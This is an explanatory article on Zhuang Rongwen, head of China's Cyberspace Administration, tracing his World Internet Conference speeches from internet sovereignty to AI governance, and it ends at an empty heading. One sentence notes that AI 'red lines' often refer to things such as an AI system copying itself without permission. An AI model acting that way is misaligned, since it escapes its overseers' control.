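# Zhuang Rongwen's speeches at the World Internet Conference on AI and cyber governance

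## Zhuang Rongwen, his agency and the Wuzhen conference

Zhuang Rongwen has directed the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, since August 2018. The CAC censors online content and regulates generative AI services. Zhuang also chairs the World Internet Conference (WIC), a China-led body that holds a summit every year in Wuzhen, a town in Zhejiang province. There he tells ministers, executives and United Nations officials from abroad how China thinks states should govern the internet and, increasingly, artificial intelligence.

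### One official, several titles

Zhuang joined the CAC as a deputy director in August 2015. In April 2018 he became a deputy head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, which directs propaganda, and four months later he took over the CAC from Xu Lin. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) pointed out that Chinese media list his posts in a set order, with the Publicity Department first, the Office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission second and the CAC third. The Party journal *Qiushi* listed the same three titles in that order when it published Zhuang's article on governing the online "ecosystem", *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, on 1 December 2026.

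In *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会主论坛举行*, a news report on that year's Wuzhen summit, Lu (2026) left the commission office out of the list of Zhuang's posts and added the chairmanship of the WIC. APNIC (2025), the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, accepted an invitation from him in a letter addressed to the "Minister" of the CAC and chair of the WIC. The address did not include a Party post.

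The commission office and the CAC are one organisation. A 2018 State Council notice described them as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it directly under the Party's Central Committee. Xi Jinping chairs the commission. The organisation uses its state nameplate to fine companies and meet foreign partners. It began in 2011 as an office within the propaganda system for managing online news and content, and laws passed in 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and privacy to its responsibilities. DigiChina used the case of the ride-hailing company DiDi to show how far these powers reach. In July 2021, two days after DiDi raised $4.4 billion in New York, the CAC opened a security review and stopped the company from registering new users. A year later the agency fined DiDi $1.2 billion and withheld the full decision on grounds of national security. The CAC publishes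 neither its budget nor its organisational structure.

The CAC came to regulate artificial intelligence largely through its work on online content. In his *Qiushi* article, Zhuang argues that AI has made it far cheaper to produce and spread material online, and harder to tell true from false. He writes that his agency's remit has therefore grown from information to data, algorithms, large models and agents. The article reports that the CAC removed 828 million items of "illegal and undesirable" information and acted against 170 million accounts between 2021 and 2025, and that more than 1,300 generative AI services have completed the required filing. These are the agency's own counts. Zhuang presents censoring content and regulating AI as one job, which explains why he does both. The job also includes hosting foreigners, since the CAC represents China in international dealings about the internet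 and has organised the Wuzhen conference from the start.

### The World Internet Conference

Near the end of the first conference, in November 2014, Chinese officials slid a draft "Wuzhen Declaration" under the doors of attendees' hotel rooms around midnight and asked for changes by eight in the morning. According to China Media Project's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task* (2022), the text called for "respect for the cyber sovereignty of all nations". Some attendees objected, and the organisers dropped the declaration. DigiChina's *China's World Internet Conference Struggles to Live Up to Its Name* (2018) judged that the draft was much closer to the Chinese government's line than to any consensus, and that the episode may have ended the event's chance of real international engagement.

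On 12 July 2022 China turned the conference into a standing organisation with headquarters in Beijing. World Internet Conference (2024) names six founders:

- GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators
- CNCERT, China's computer emergency response team
- CNNIC, which runs China's domain name registry
- Alibaba
- Tencent
- Zhijiang Lab, a research institute

GSMA is the only one of the six from outside China. The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023) noted that the CAC has direct authority over CNCERT and CNNIC. Both therefore answer to Zhuang, who also regulates two of the others.

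The organisation had about 100 members from 20 countries at its founding, according to China Daily's *President welcomes founding of World Internet Conference as international body* (2022). It later claimed 190 members from around 40 countries. The members are companies, institutes, associations and individuals, and the WIC has no evident power to bind governments. A General Assembly meets every five years. Zhuang chairs the Council, which runs the organisation between assemblies, and a Secretariat does the daily work. At its session on 6 November 2025, the Council adopted the annual work report, approved new committees on e-commerce and digital cultural heritage, and passed a list of new members (China Daily, 2025).

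Attendance at the conference has varied with politics. By 2018 the United States had been sending junior embassy staff and the European Commission mid-level officials who took detailed notes, while Russia and the Central Asian states sent senior delegations. The chief executives of Apple, Google and Cisco all came in 2017. Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026) reported about 1,800 delegates from 138 countries and regions at the 2026 summit, with a Spanish deputy prime minister among the opening speakers. Because a country needs only one delegate to be counted, attendance at the ministerial meeting is probably a better measure of official interest. Science and Technology Daily's *2026 Wuzhen Summit Concluded, Key Outcomes Released* (2026) reported that ministerial-level officials from nearly 20 countries attended that meeting.

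The most senior Chinese speaker usually addresses the opening ceremony. Xi spoke in person in 2015 and by video in 2023, and Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote in 2026. In 2025 the speaker was Li Shulei, who heads the Publicity Department and is thus Zhuang's superior there, while Zhuang hosted the ceremony, as WIPO's *Director General Daren Tang Extended Congratulations via Video* records. When Zhuang gives a speech himself, it may be at the main forum, a separate plenary session. In 2026 the forum was held the same afternoon, so he spoke after the premier had set out the official position.

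### Xi's formula of 2015

Much of what Zhuang says at Wuzhen goes back to one speech. On 16 December 2015 Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping*, called on countries to build a "community of shared future in cyberspace". He set out four principles for changing how the world governs the internet:

- Respect for cyber sovereignty. Each country chooses its own path of development and its own way of regulating the internet, and takes part in international governance as an equal.
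- Maintenance of peace and security. Countries keep cyberspace from becoming a battlefield, fight crime there and do not seek their own security at the expense of others.
- Promotion of openness and cooperation. Countries give up zero-sum thinking and share the benefits of the internet.
- Cultivation of good order. Users may express their minds, but within the law, and "moral teachings" guide how people use the internet.

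Chinese officials cite these as the "four principles", together with "five proposals" from the same speech. Xi's first proposal was to build internet infrastructure faster and connect more of the developing world. The second was an online platform for cultural exchange, and the third was innovation in the digital economy. The fourth dealt with security, including agreed international rules and a convention against terrorism in cyberspace. The fifth was a governance system that promotes "equity and justice".

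The principles can conflict. A government that blocks a foreign platform can appeal to the first, and the platform's users can appeal to the third. Xi gave no rule for such cases, though he listed sovereignty first. A 2019 concept document, printed in China Daily's *Jointly Build a Community with a Shared Future in Cyberspace* (2019), made his vision of a "community with a shared future in cyberspace" "a permanent theme" of the conference. The official themes of the 2023, 2025 and 2026 summits all end with that phrase.

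### What cyberspace sovereignty would permit

In 2019 the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University published *Sovereignty in Cyberspace: Theory and Practice*, the fullest statement of the idea to come out of the conference's circle. The paper defines sovereignty in cyberspace as the "supremacy and independence" of a state over "cyber entities, behavior, infrastructure, information, and governance in its territory". Including "information" gives the state supremacy over what people there can read and write, a much larger claim than the fairly ordinary one of authority over cables and companies on its soil.

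Four rights follow from the definition.

*Independence* is the right to choose a model of regulation "free from any external interference", a phrase close to Xi's. Under this principle, a state could block foreign news sites and treat another government's complaint as interference.

*Equality* is a state's right to help make international rules on equal terms with all other states. A country that came late to the internet could use this right to reopen arrangements that others had made without it.

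*Jurisdiction* covers legislation, administration and the courts. A state may pass laws on information, such as what a chatbot may tell its users, as well as on equipment. Administration would cover licensing, inspections and orders to delete. The state's courts can hear the resulting cases, and if the harmful activity took place abroad, the state may ask the other country for judicial assistance.

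*Self-defence* is the right to take "legal and proper measures" under the UN Charter against infringement from outside. It is the vaguest of the four. An attack on a power grid would surely count as infringement, but the institutes do not make clear whether a hostile broadcast would.

The institutes say sovereignty has limits. A state should not use the internet to interfere in other countries' affairs, and at home it should protect its citizens' "legal rights". The state's own law largely decides what those rights are, which weakens the second limit. The institutes also deny that sovereignty means isolation or splitting up cyberspace. To support the general principle, they cite UN expert reports from 2013 and 2015, which accept that sovereignty applies to what states do with information technology. The quoted sentences don't specify how much control over speech this allows, and the institutes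 acknowledge that countries understand the principle differently.

### Who makes the rules

The UN Groups of Governmental Experts, which wrote those reports, are an example of multilateral governance, in which states decide, usually through the United Nations. Governments put forward the experts, and companies and campaigners are not members. In multistakeholder governance, companies, engineers and civil society help make the rules alongside states. The standard example is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the world's domain names. The United States has favoured the multistakeholder model, while China has favoured the multilateral one.

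Xi's phrase in 2015 was "a multilateral approach with multi-party participation". He listed companies, technical communities, non-governmental institutions and individual citizens among those with a role, so the Chinese position does not exclude them. It is less clear what they could do if states disagreed with them.

Critics have seen the WIC as a rival to the multistakeholder bodies. Brookings' *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body* argued that Beijing hoped the new organisation would displace them, and the Internet Governance Project wrote that outsiders had dozens of ways to engage with China without it, including through ICANN and the regional address registries. But APNIC, one of those registries, called itself an early supporter of the summit in its letter to Zhuang and said the 2025 theme "resonates deeply" with its mission. Although supporters of both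 governance models attended Wuzhen, DigiChina found in 2018 that they had hardly any substantive exchange there.

### How to read the speeches

Most of what outsiders know of Zhuang's Wuzhen speeches comes from press summaries. Lu summarizes the speech of 3 November 2026 in one paragraph, which is introduced with "Zhuang Rongwen pointed out" and has no direct quotations, so a reader cannot tell his words from the reporter's. A topic's absence from a summary is also weak evidence that the speaker didn't mention it. China never officially released the full text of the speech that the Party theorist Wang Huning gave at the 2017 opening. Xi's April 2016 speech on cybersecurity in Beijing was at first known only from Xinhua's report, as DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Gives Speech at Cybersecurity and Informatization Work Conference* (2016) noted, and the full text came out later.

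Chinese officials also build their speeches from the top leader's phrases. In Lu's summary, Zhuang starts with remarks on AI that Xi had made in July, then turns to Li Qiang's keynote of that morning before making his own points. Li also credited Xi's 2015 idea near the start of his keynote, according to Wu and Shang (2026), in *李强出席2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会开幕式并发表主旨演讲*. A striking line from Zhuang may therefore be someone else's. In 2023 Xi spoke of taking the shared community "to a new stage". Zhuang (2025), in *New Year message from Chair of the World Internet Conference*, wanted it to reach "a higher level", and the 2026 summary repeats that wording. Zhuang may still choose which phrases to use, what to put next to them and what to leave out.

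Signed articles are better evidence because they exist in full. However, a byline does not show who drafted the text, and the articles address a different audience. In *Qiushi*, Zhuang twice quotes Xi's warning that a party which cannot get past the internet cannot stay in power for long, and he calls for taking the initiative in an international "struggle" over public opinion. Neither point appears in the summary of his remarks to foreign guests at Wuzhen four weeks earlier. The reporter may have cut them, but it seems more likely that Zhuang did not make these points there.

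A change of vocabulary between two English reports of Zhuang's speeches may come from the translator, which can only be determined by checking the Chinese text. The Party's official English name for Zhuang's department uses "Publicity", while David Cowhig (2026), who translated the *Qiushi* article, uses "Propaganda" for the same Chinese word. The 2019 sovereignty paper also circulates in English as *Network Sovereignty* (2019). Official translations of Xi's phrase about a community use "shared future", while some others use "shared destiny".

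## 2018 to 2022: internet sovereignty before generative AI

On 16 September 2018, in Zhuang's second month as director, *Qiushi* published an essay that was his first major statement in the role. Less than eight weeks later, he gave two speeches to foreign guests at Wuzhen. DigiChina's *China’s New Top Internet Official Lays Out Agenda for Party Control Online* (2018) includes a full English translation of the essay, while the evidence for the speeches comes from reports in Chinese state media.

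### The *Qiushi* essay of September 2018

The essay responds to a speech Xi gave at a national conference on propaganda work. Zhuang worries that the Party has lost its old means of controlling what people read. He writes that it used to manage the media by deciding who could gather and edit the news, but now "everyone has a microphone". He calls the internet a "transmitter and amplifier of all kinds of risks".

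His remedies start with Party leadership. Officials must control "harmful political information", meaning material that distorts the history of the Party, the nation or the army, rejects the Party's leadership, attacks its policies or misrepresents its leaders. Rumours and terrorist videos end the same list. Internet companies should be the "first line of defense" in managing content. Zhuang also wants a national command system, linked to the main platforms, for responding to surges of public sentiment. Editors from the official press should build large followings on social media, and ordinary users should correct one another in a "people's war for the governance of the online environment". DigiChina called the "people's war" a relatively new phrase, though many of the essay's themes had appeared in Xi's speeches.

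Zhuang leaves room for complaint. He warns officials not to respond simplistically to opinions that people have "correctly expressed", or even to fierce criticism, and asks them to take up constructive suggestions quickly. But officials decide what counts as correct, and he also wants them to put "mistaken viewpoints" right without delay.

In the last part of the essay, on the outside world, Zhuang writes that "information dissemination knows no national boundaries, but sovereignty exists in cyberspace". He calls respect for cyber sovereignty and the protection of national security "basic preconditions" for openness and cooperation. He restates Xi's 2015 principle of sovereignty almost unchanged, and adds that no country should practise "cyber hegemony", interfere in another's internal affairs or tolerate online acts that harm another's security.

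### Two speeches at Wuzhen, November 2018

On 8 November Zhuang spoke at a ministerial forum on the digital divide, which had more than 20 speakers from 14 countries. China Daily, which hosted the forum, published the fullest account, *'Bridging the Digital Divide' ministerial forum held in Wuzhen* (2018). Zhuang called on countries to build networks faster, use rural e-commerce to reduce poverty, offer people cheaper and better information services, and teach more digital skills so that people could protect themselves online. This was a practical message for developing countries, some of which already had Chinese suppliers. Garba Shehu, an aide to Nigeria's president, also spoke at the forum and credited Huawei with an important role in getting more Nigerians online.

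Zhuang made the closing remarks the next day. According to *Event stresses tech's role in improving lives* (Ouyang, Liu and Cheng, 2018), he described the internet as a growing force behind China's economic transformation and social progress that also gave new impetus to the internet's development worldwide. He asked for a better environment for innovation, more exchange between countries, faster construction of global networks, secure data and a narrower digital divide. He mentioned AI once, listing it with cloud computing and big data as a technology to develop. This is the earliest known mention of AI in his Wuzhen speeches as director. As reported, he did not link AI to any risk or propose rules for it.

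*5th WIC concludes in eastern China's Zhejiang Province* (Zheng, 2018) quotes another passage, in which Zhuang encouraged all nations to improve internet infrastructure, the digital economy, cybersecurity and cultural exchange. These are four of the five proposals Xi made in 2015. The fifth, governance, is an odd omission because the conference's theme that year included "Collective Governance". Zheng may have cut it, but also wrote that officials and scholars had failed to find common ground on governance, so Zhuang may have had little to announce.

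### How the essay and the speeches compare

| Subject | *Qiushi*, September 2018 | Wuzhen, November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the internet | Whoever masters it "holds the initiative of the era" | A driver of economic growth and social progress |
| Users | A force for the Party to mobilise in cleaning up the internet | People who need access, cheaper services and digital skills |
| New technology | Early warning of shifts in public opinion; removal of illegal material from recommendation feeds, short videos and live streams; no mention of AI | Cloud computing, big data and AI as technologies to develop |
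| Security | National security and the Party's authority | Data security and users' ability to protect themselves |
| Foreign countries | Partners in exchange, and an audience for China's account of itself | Partners in building networks and sharing the gains |

Zhuang's essay and his remarks at Wuzhen barely overlap in subject. DigiChina noted that the essay had little on the CAC's other responsibilities, such as cybersecurity and regulation of the digital economy, which are roughly the subjects Zhuang discussed at Wuzhen. They differ partly because he wrote the essay in response to a speech on propaganda, while at Wuzhen he spoke to foreign ministers and executives.

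The texts do not appear to conflict. No report has Zhuang telling foreigners anything that the essay contradicts, such as that information moves freely in China or that the Party leaves the internet alone. The essay also connects control at home with cooperation abroad. If every state may choose how to manage its own internet, the system Zhuang describes in the rest of the essay is China's choice, and other governments have no right to object to it.

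Foreign guests at Wuzhen did hear this principle, but according to the reports it came from Huang Kunming, then Zhuang's superior as head of the Publicity Department, who gave the opening keynote on 7 November. Gan reported in *China reasserts its right to manage the internet its own way* that Huang defended each country's right to choose its development path, governance model and public policy for the internet. The wording is almost the same as in Zhuang's essay. Zhuang followed with two speeches on cooperation. Neither man explains to the guests, in any of these reports, what China's model involves for a Chinese user. That information was already public, however, because DigiChina had published its translation of the essay six weeks before the conference.

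The essay fits the principle less well where Zhuang calls for China to strengthen its "international dissemination capabilities" and become skilled at using social media to present itself to the world. China blocks Google, Facebook and Twitter, as Gan pointed out, so Chinese officials could address foreign readers on platforms that they closed to readers at home. Zhuang can answer that he promises to respect other countries' laws, which permit this. But China has this advantage only because other countries have chosen a more open model than its own.

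### Foreign criticism and the Chinese reply

The conference presented itself as a place for China and the world to communicate, but a member of the Brookings Institution's delegation left all their usual devices at home. The delegate opened a temporary email account and took a rented phone and a laptop with an empty hard drive, both with VPN software. *Can China have difficult conversations about the internet?*, the delegate's account for Brookings, calls the contrast ironic and describes the conference as a showcase for China's alternative to multistakeholder governance. China Media Project judged that China wanted more say in shaping global cyberspace and a way to "legitimise its own views on governance".

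The Brookings delegate also made an economic argument using Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of points connected to it. China had about 800 million internet users, a fifth of the world's total, so a purely Chinese network would have 4% (0.2 × 0.2) of the value of a global one. By the same formula, the rest of the world, with four-fifths of the users, would keep 64%. The remaining 32%, the value of the connections between the two, would be lost. A complete split would therefore hurt both sides, but China far more.

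The figures overstate the loss. The formula treats every possible connection as equally valuable, although most people deal mainly with others who share their language. It also treats the border as completely closed. The delegate conceded that China was not entirely cut off, and quoted a Chinese investor who said that people still got the information they needed "for economic modernization". The delegate replied that doing business is only one benefit of being connected.

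Some foreigners were receptive to China's position. The Internet Governance Project took part in an invitation-only roundtable on norms in cyberspace, where about half of the 24 speakers were Chinese, including one from the CAC. It reported that the Chinese speakers argued for cyber sovereignty and for rules made by governments, and that most of the foreign speakers spoke favourably of this approach. The foreign speakers came from ICANN, the European Union, the World Economic Forum and several universities, among others, so they were not simply China's allies. But two of the institutions that published the sovereignty paper a year later, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and Wuhan University, sponsored the session and presumably drew up the guest list. The agreement was also rather general, and one speaker complained that the discussion was too similar to the previous year's.

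Chinese officials answered the critics by invoking each country's right to choose its own model of internet governance. In his keynote, Huang promised to fight "all forms of hegemony" in the running of cyberspace, implying that the countries imposing their will were the ones that wanted everyone to adopt one model. Some speakers at the roundtable gave developing countries a reason to agree, arguing that because the United States had consolidated its lead and the European Union had already written major regulations, countries like China had to "join hands" to form their own norms.

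This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks one country should set the rules for all. It does not answer the complaint about openness, because the "country" that chooses is in practice its government. Zhuang's essay describes no way for Chinese users to choose a different model, and it lists rejection of the Party's leadership among the things officials must control. The reply also does not address the worry, which Gan reported, that the "China model" was spreading, since a government that copies Chinese censorship is also exercising its right to choose.

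The two sides found it easier to talk about AI. The Brookings delegation joined a roundtable with Chinese think tanks. The first half was about relations between the two countries in cyberspace, and the discussion barely moved beyond the trade war. In the second half, on AI, the participants shared concerns about ethics, discrimination and the future of work. AI was already a subject of policy discussion at Wuzhen in 2018, even though Zhuang mentioned it only in a list.

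### The speeches of 2019 to 2022

At the sixth conference, on 21 October 2019, Zhuang spoke at a forum on "media convergence", the merging of newspapers and broadcasters with online platforms. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, organised the forum. According to China Daily's *Integrated approach crucial to advancing media convergence*, he said the internet had produced new products and platforms that helped people share information and enriched their lives. He said media outlets were using AI, big data and virtual reality to make new products.

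Zhuang had also promoted media convergence in his *Qiushi* essay, saying that the official media needed to win back an audience that was moving to newer outlets. The report of his 2019 speech includes his praise for the policy but not this reason.

Cheng and Liu (2019) reported in *Development of internet a shared global responsibility* that Zhuang's deputy, Liu Liehong, closed that year's conference on 22 October with a call for more dialogue between economies in an uncertain world. John Hoffman, the chief executive of GSMA, welcomed China's efforts but called it "vital" that the industry develop through a multistakeholder approach. GSMA nevertheless became a founder of the WIC in 2022.

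A two-day Internet Development Forum opened at Wuzhen under the conference's name on 23 November 2020. Zhuang spoke mainly about the pandemic. *Xi: Create new paradigm for cybersecurity* (Cheng, Hu and Ma, 2020) quotes him as saying that China had used big data and AI "in resource allocation and epidemic prevention". He added that China had shared this experience with other countries "without reservation", and claimed that the world had widely praised it. He also promised to help underdeveloped regions improve their technology. The article's headline comes from a letter in which Xi called for a new order in cybersecurity.

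By now AI had gone from a technology worth developing to one the Chinese state used and offered to share. But none of these reports show Zhuang treating AI as something governments need to regulate.

The record for the next two summits is thin. Zhuang presided over the opening ceremony on 26 September 2021, according to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, while Vice-Premier Liu He gave the keynote by video. No text or summary of a speech by Zhuang that year is known. WIPO's account includes an example of the cooperation he had been recommending. Under a 2019 agreement with the CAC, WIPO's arbitration centre became the only non-Chinese body to settle disputes over China's national domain names, and it received its hundredth such case in August 2021. This arrangement fits the Chinese idea of sovereignty well, because the foreign body settles disputes by agreement with the Chinese regulator.

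World Internet Conference's *2022 Wuzhen Summit* (2023) records that Zhuang gave a keynote at the plenary meeting on 9 November 2022, during the first summit after the WIC became an international organisation. The text of that speech is not known either. A government white paper issued two days earlier shows the official position at the time, though not what Zhuang himself said. An extract in China Daily (2022) describes the "community with a shared future in cyberspace" as a plan based on respect for cyber sovereignty.

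His New Year greetings of 31 December 2022, which World Internet Conference (2022) published in full, are closer to his own words. Zhuang thanked members, repeated Xi's hopes for the new organisation and looked forward to a fairer, more open and more secure cyberspace. He mentioned neither sovereignty nor AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT a month before.

No speech by Zhuang at a foreign event is known from these years. MWC Barcelona, the mobile industry's annual trade fair, lists him as a speaker, but the page is undated and has only a biography, which mentions a doctorate in engineering and earlier posts in overseas Chinese affairs and press regulation. His only known speech there was on 27 February 2024, at a WIC forum on linking computing centres into networks. According to China Daily's summary (2024), Zhuang said that 5G, big data and AI were increasing the demand for computing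 power, and he called for efficient, secure, low-carbon networks.

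## 2023 to 2025: AI becomes the main subject

Zhuang did not mention AI in his New Year greetings for 2023, but on 26 June that year he gave a speech about it at the Nishan Dialogue on Digital Civilization in Qufu. The dialogue was the first themed event the WIC held as an international organisation. About 400 people took part in person or online, including representatives of UNESCO and GSMA.

Three reports of the speech differ a good deal. China Daily (2023) quoted Zhuang as saying that cybersecurity issues had become "more prominent" as AI entered daily life. He named data misuse and algorithmic discrimination as common problems with generative AI, and wanted more study of its legal and ethical issues. Xinhua's *WIC Nishan Dialogue on Digital Civilization held in birthplace of Confucius* (2023) reported his call to seize the opportunities of AI and find good ways of governing it, but mentioned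 no particular risk. A second China Daily report (2023) makes the speech sound like a celebration of AI, which he praised for transforming production, daily life and governance.

These are Zhuang's earliest known remarks to foreigners on the need to govern AI. European or American regulators could have named the same two risks. The CAC had gone further at home in April, when it published draft rules requiring generative AI output to reflect "core socialist values". It issued the final version two weeks after the Qufu speech. None of the three reports records Zhuang mentioning that requirement.

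### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It sets out the position Zhuang represents, though it is a government statement and the wording is not his. The English text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has eleven points.

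Several of them could appear in a Western document. Developers should make AI more explainable, protect personal data, avoid discrimination and keep AI under human control. Governments should test AI according to its level of risk and regulate it in tiers. Major powers should be "prudent and responsible" about military uses.

The first point asks for "people-centered" development that increases human wellbeing, "on the premise of ensuring social security". The Chinese phrase translated as "social security" refers to the security of society, not welfare payments.

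Other points deal with access to AI. China holds that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use it, and wants the technology available to the public on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping tells Chinese internet conference he seeks keen eye on AI* (2023) noted that the announcement followed new American restrictions on advanced chips, which are plainly the target of these objections.

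Developing countries should have a larger voice and receive help building their capacity. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about a body to govern AI. This is a cautious promise, since a government can support discussions without agreeing to obey any resulting body. Companies, institutes and individuals may also take part, much as in Xi's 2015 formula.

The word "cyberspace" does not appear in the English text, yet four of the claims China makes about the internet have close counterparts there.

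| Claim about the internet | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Each state chooses its own way of regulating | Cooperation with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries" |
| A state's laws apply to online activity in its territory | Suppliers of AI to another country "strictly abide by" its laws |
| No state interferes in another's affairs through the internet | No use of AI to spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "social systems and social order" |
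| States take part in rule-making as equals | Equal rights for all countries, whatever their "social system", and equal rules |

The clause on suppliers goes furthest because it puts a duty on whoever provides the service, whereas in 2015 Xi mainly asked governments not to interfere with one another. The duty is harder to meet for AI than for older services. A search engine can obey a speech law by removing links, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so its supplier has to train or filter the model to suit each country's law. The Chinese text also says that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction, which the English omits.

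The clause also applies to Chinese companies, so one that offers a chatbot in Europe should follow European privacy law. However, the clause doesn't address political biases that a model acquired in China unless local law does. For example, a Chinese chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings with a user in Nairobi probably breaks no Kenyan law.

The two versions also differ on manipulation. In English, China opposes "using AI technologies for the purposes of manipulating public opinion", which sounds like a general ban. In Chinese, it opposes using *advantages* in AI technology to do this, and the sentence follows directly from the one about supplying AI to other countries. On that reading, the clause targets a technologically strong state that manipulates the public of a weaker one, and does not cover a government that steers opinion among its own citizens.

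In March 2025 Zhuang addressed a forum of Chinese internet media in Nanning. According to China Daily (2025), he urged them to use AI for more personalised and interactive communication and to keep increasing their influence, and said that influencing public opinion was one of their tasks. This is consistent with the Chinese wording of the Initiative but harder to reconcile with the English, unless persuasion by state media counts as guidance rather than manipulation.

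### Zhuang at the summits

The surviving records of the Wuzhen summits from these three years contain remarkably few of Zhuang's own words on AI, given how much the WIC now discussed it.

At the November 2023 summit, attention centred on Xi's video speech. He asked all parties to respect cyber sovereignty and opposed "bloc confrontation" and an arms race in cyberspace, the South China Morning Post reported. No report quotes Zhuang at that summit. His known remarks from that autumn concern the WIC itself. At a September meeting with Francis Gurry, the WIC's vice-chair and a former head of WIPO, he said the organisation needed a long-term vision, regional and themed events and a series of "public goods", according to a newsletter from World Internet Conference (2023).

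Zhuang was not prominent at the regional events that followed. He attended the opening of the WIC's first Asia-Pacific summit in Hong Kong in April 2025, but Renmin University of China's account of the event does not mention a speech by him. Li Shulei, the head of the Publicity Department, was the senior speaker at a WIC forum on the "Digital Silk Road" in Quanzhou that July. Li promised a "win-win" approach to the digital economy and stressed law-based governance of cyberspace, according to China Daily's *China Eyes Enhancing Digital Partnership* (2025).

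The 2024 summit's title included "AI-for-Good", a phrase from the Initiative. WIPO's *Embracing a People-Centered and AI-for-Good Digital Future* (2024) records that Zhuang hosted the opening ceremony on 20 November and that Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the keynote. Any views that Zhuang, the country's chief AI regulator, expressed at the summit went unreported. RTHK's *2024 World Internet Conference officially opens* (2024) lists Ding's four proposals as better global governance, more technical collaboration, fair access to the internet and laws to protect cybersecurity. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Xi Jinping Sends Congratulations to the Opening Ceremony* (2024) summarises Xi's video message, in which he credited AI and other new technologies with improving humanity's ability to understand the world and warned of "unpredictable risks", another phrase from the Initiative.

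On 6 November 2025, Zhuang gave a keynote at a symposium in Wuzhen for the tenth anniversary of Xi's formula. China Daily (2025) reported only that "participants agreed" that the idea had won growing recognition abroad, and that countries should develop AI for the greater good and use it to narrow the digital divide. As chair of the host organisation, Zhuang may well have said something similar, but this is the organisers' account of a meeting of more than 100 people.

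He hosted the opening ceremony the next day. Wang (2025), in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens in east China*, reported that attendees had "agreed on four core principles", including respect for national cyber sovereignty and diverse models of governance. The more than 1,600 attendees came from over 130 countries and regions, and Wang does not mention a vote or a signed text. In 2014, some guests objected when the organisers tried to attribute a similar sentiment to everyone present.

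### The signed article of autumn 2025

Before the 2025 summit, Zhuang published an article in *Zhongguo Wangxin*, the CAC's monthly magazine. According to China Daily's *Xi champions shared future in cyberspace* (2025), he wrote that Xi views the internet from the standpoint of humanity's future, and that Xi's vision offers "theoretical guidance and action guidelines" for the secure, stable and prosperous development of cyberspace worldwide.

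In 2015 Xi put forward principles and proposals for other countries to take up. Ten years later Zhuang goes further and presents them as guidance for the world, in language that Chinese officials normally use for Party doctrine, which they have to follow but foreign ministers do not. In an interview with People's Daily (2025) on 2 December, he credited Xi's thinking with the "scientific guidance" of China's own cybersecurity work.

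China Daily's report opens with the claim that AI has made the vision more relevant, but it attributes this to "experts", so the claim may not be Zhuang's. The report also lists the documents that have developed the vision since 2015, ending with the Global AI Governance Initiative. It therefore treats China's AI policy as a continuation of its internet policy, as the table above suggests. Capital FM (2025), a Kenyan outlet, carried the same report, so Zhuang's sentence reached some readers well outside the conference.

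### What other officials said in 2025

Wu Dong, the chief engineer under Zhuang at the CAC, was more specific when he spoke at a forum on frontier models during the summit. *AI future depends as much on responsible governance as technology, experts say* (Li, 2025) reports that Wu called AI "an irreversible trend" and said China would keep giving priority to its development from 2026 to 2030, with a focus on basic research, open-source ecosystems and industrial clusters. He added that innovation needs sound governance and reliable data.

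Yang Jianwen, a deputy director of the CAC, spoke on 9 November at a session on law. He named data security gaps, algorithmic bias and deepfakes as risks. He called for better laws, ethical guidelines, faster work on technical standards and stronger enforcement against illegal uses of AI.

At the same session, the call for legal "red lines" came from Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, rather than from the CAC. *Officials call for legal 'red lines' to guide AI growth* (Jiang, 2025) attributes it to senior officials in general, but quotes Li as saying that China would "precisely set legal red lines and high lines", presumably meaning prohibitions and standards to aim for. In AI safety circles, "red lines" often refers to things no AI system should ever do, such as copying itself without permission, but Li named none in his reported remarks. Beijing's chief prosecutor gave examples of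 cases involving deleted training data, data stolen from AI companies' servers and copyright infringement with a generative model.

### The WIC's AI committee and its safety report

The WIC's own work on AI began with a working group of nearly 40 members, which first met in August 2023. That November the WIC issued a paper on responsible generative AI. At the 2024 summit it set up a permanent Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which runs programmes on standards, safety and industry. The committee has more than 190 members, according to China Daily (2025). Its chief chair is Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and directs Zhijiang Lab. Alibaba and the lab are founders of the WIC. The WIC Council, which Zhuang chairs, approved further candidates for the committee's leadership in 2025, according to CRI Online's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit 2025 Concludes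 Successfully* (2025).

On 8 November 2025 the committee released a report on how to build a worldwide system for AI safety and governance. Two researchers who lead the safety programme presented it: Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They argue that efforts to govern AI around the world are increasingly fragmented. China Daily (2025) lists the four challenges they identify:

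- preventing and responding to global safety and security risks
- reconciling countries with different capacities and needs
- getting many kinds of organisation to act together
- overcoming obstacles from geopolitics and ideology

They propose a global system centred on the United Nations, with coordinated responses to risk, help for countries that lack capacity, scientific assessment, and stronger "compliance review and oversight". The last item goes beyond the Initiative, in which China proposes no way to check whether states keep their promises.

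The report is not legally binding on governments, the WIC's members or the CAC, and the WIC hopes only that it will be a "useful reference". Its influence will depend on people who can take its ideas to more powerful bodies. Zeng could be one of them, since China Daily's *Seminar reviews a decade of cyberspace community* (2024) lists him as a member of a UN advisory body on AI. A Cambridge academic's involvement also makes the report harder to dismiss as Chinese government opinion, although the Chinese government already favoured its main recommendation.

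### The rules for AI providers in China

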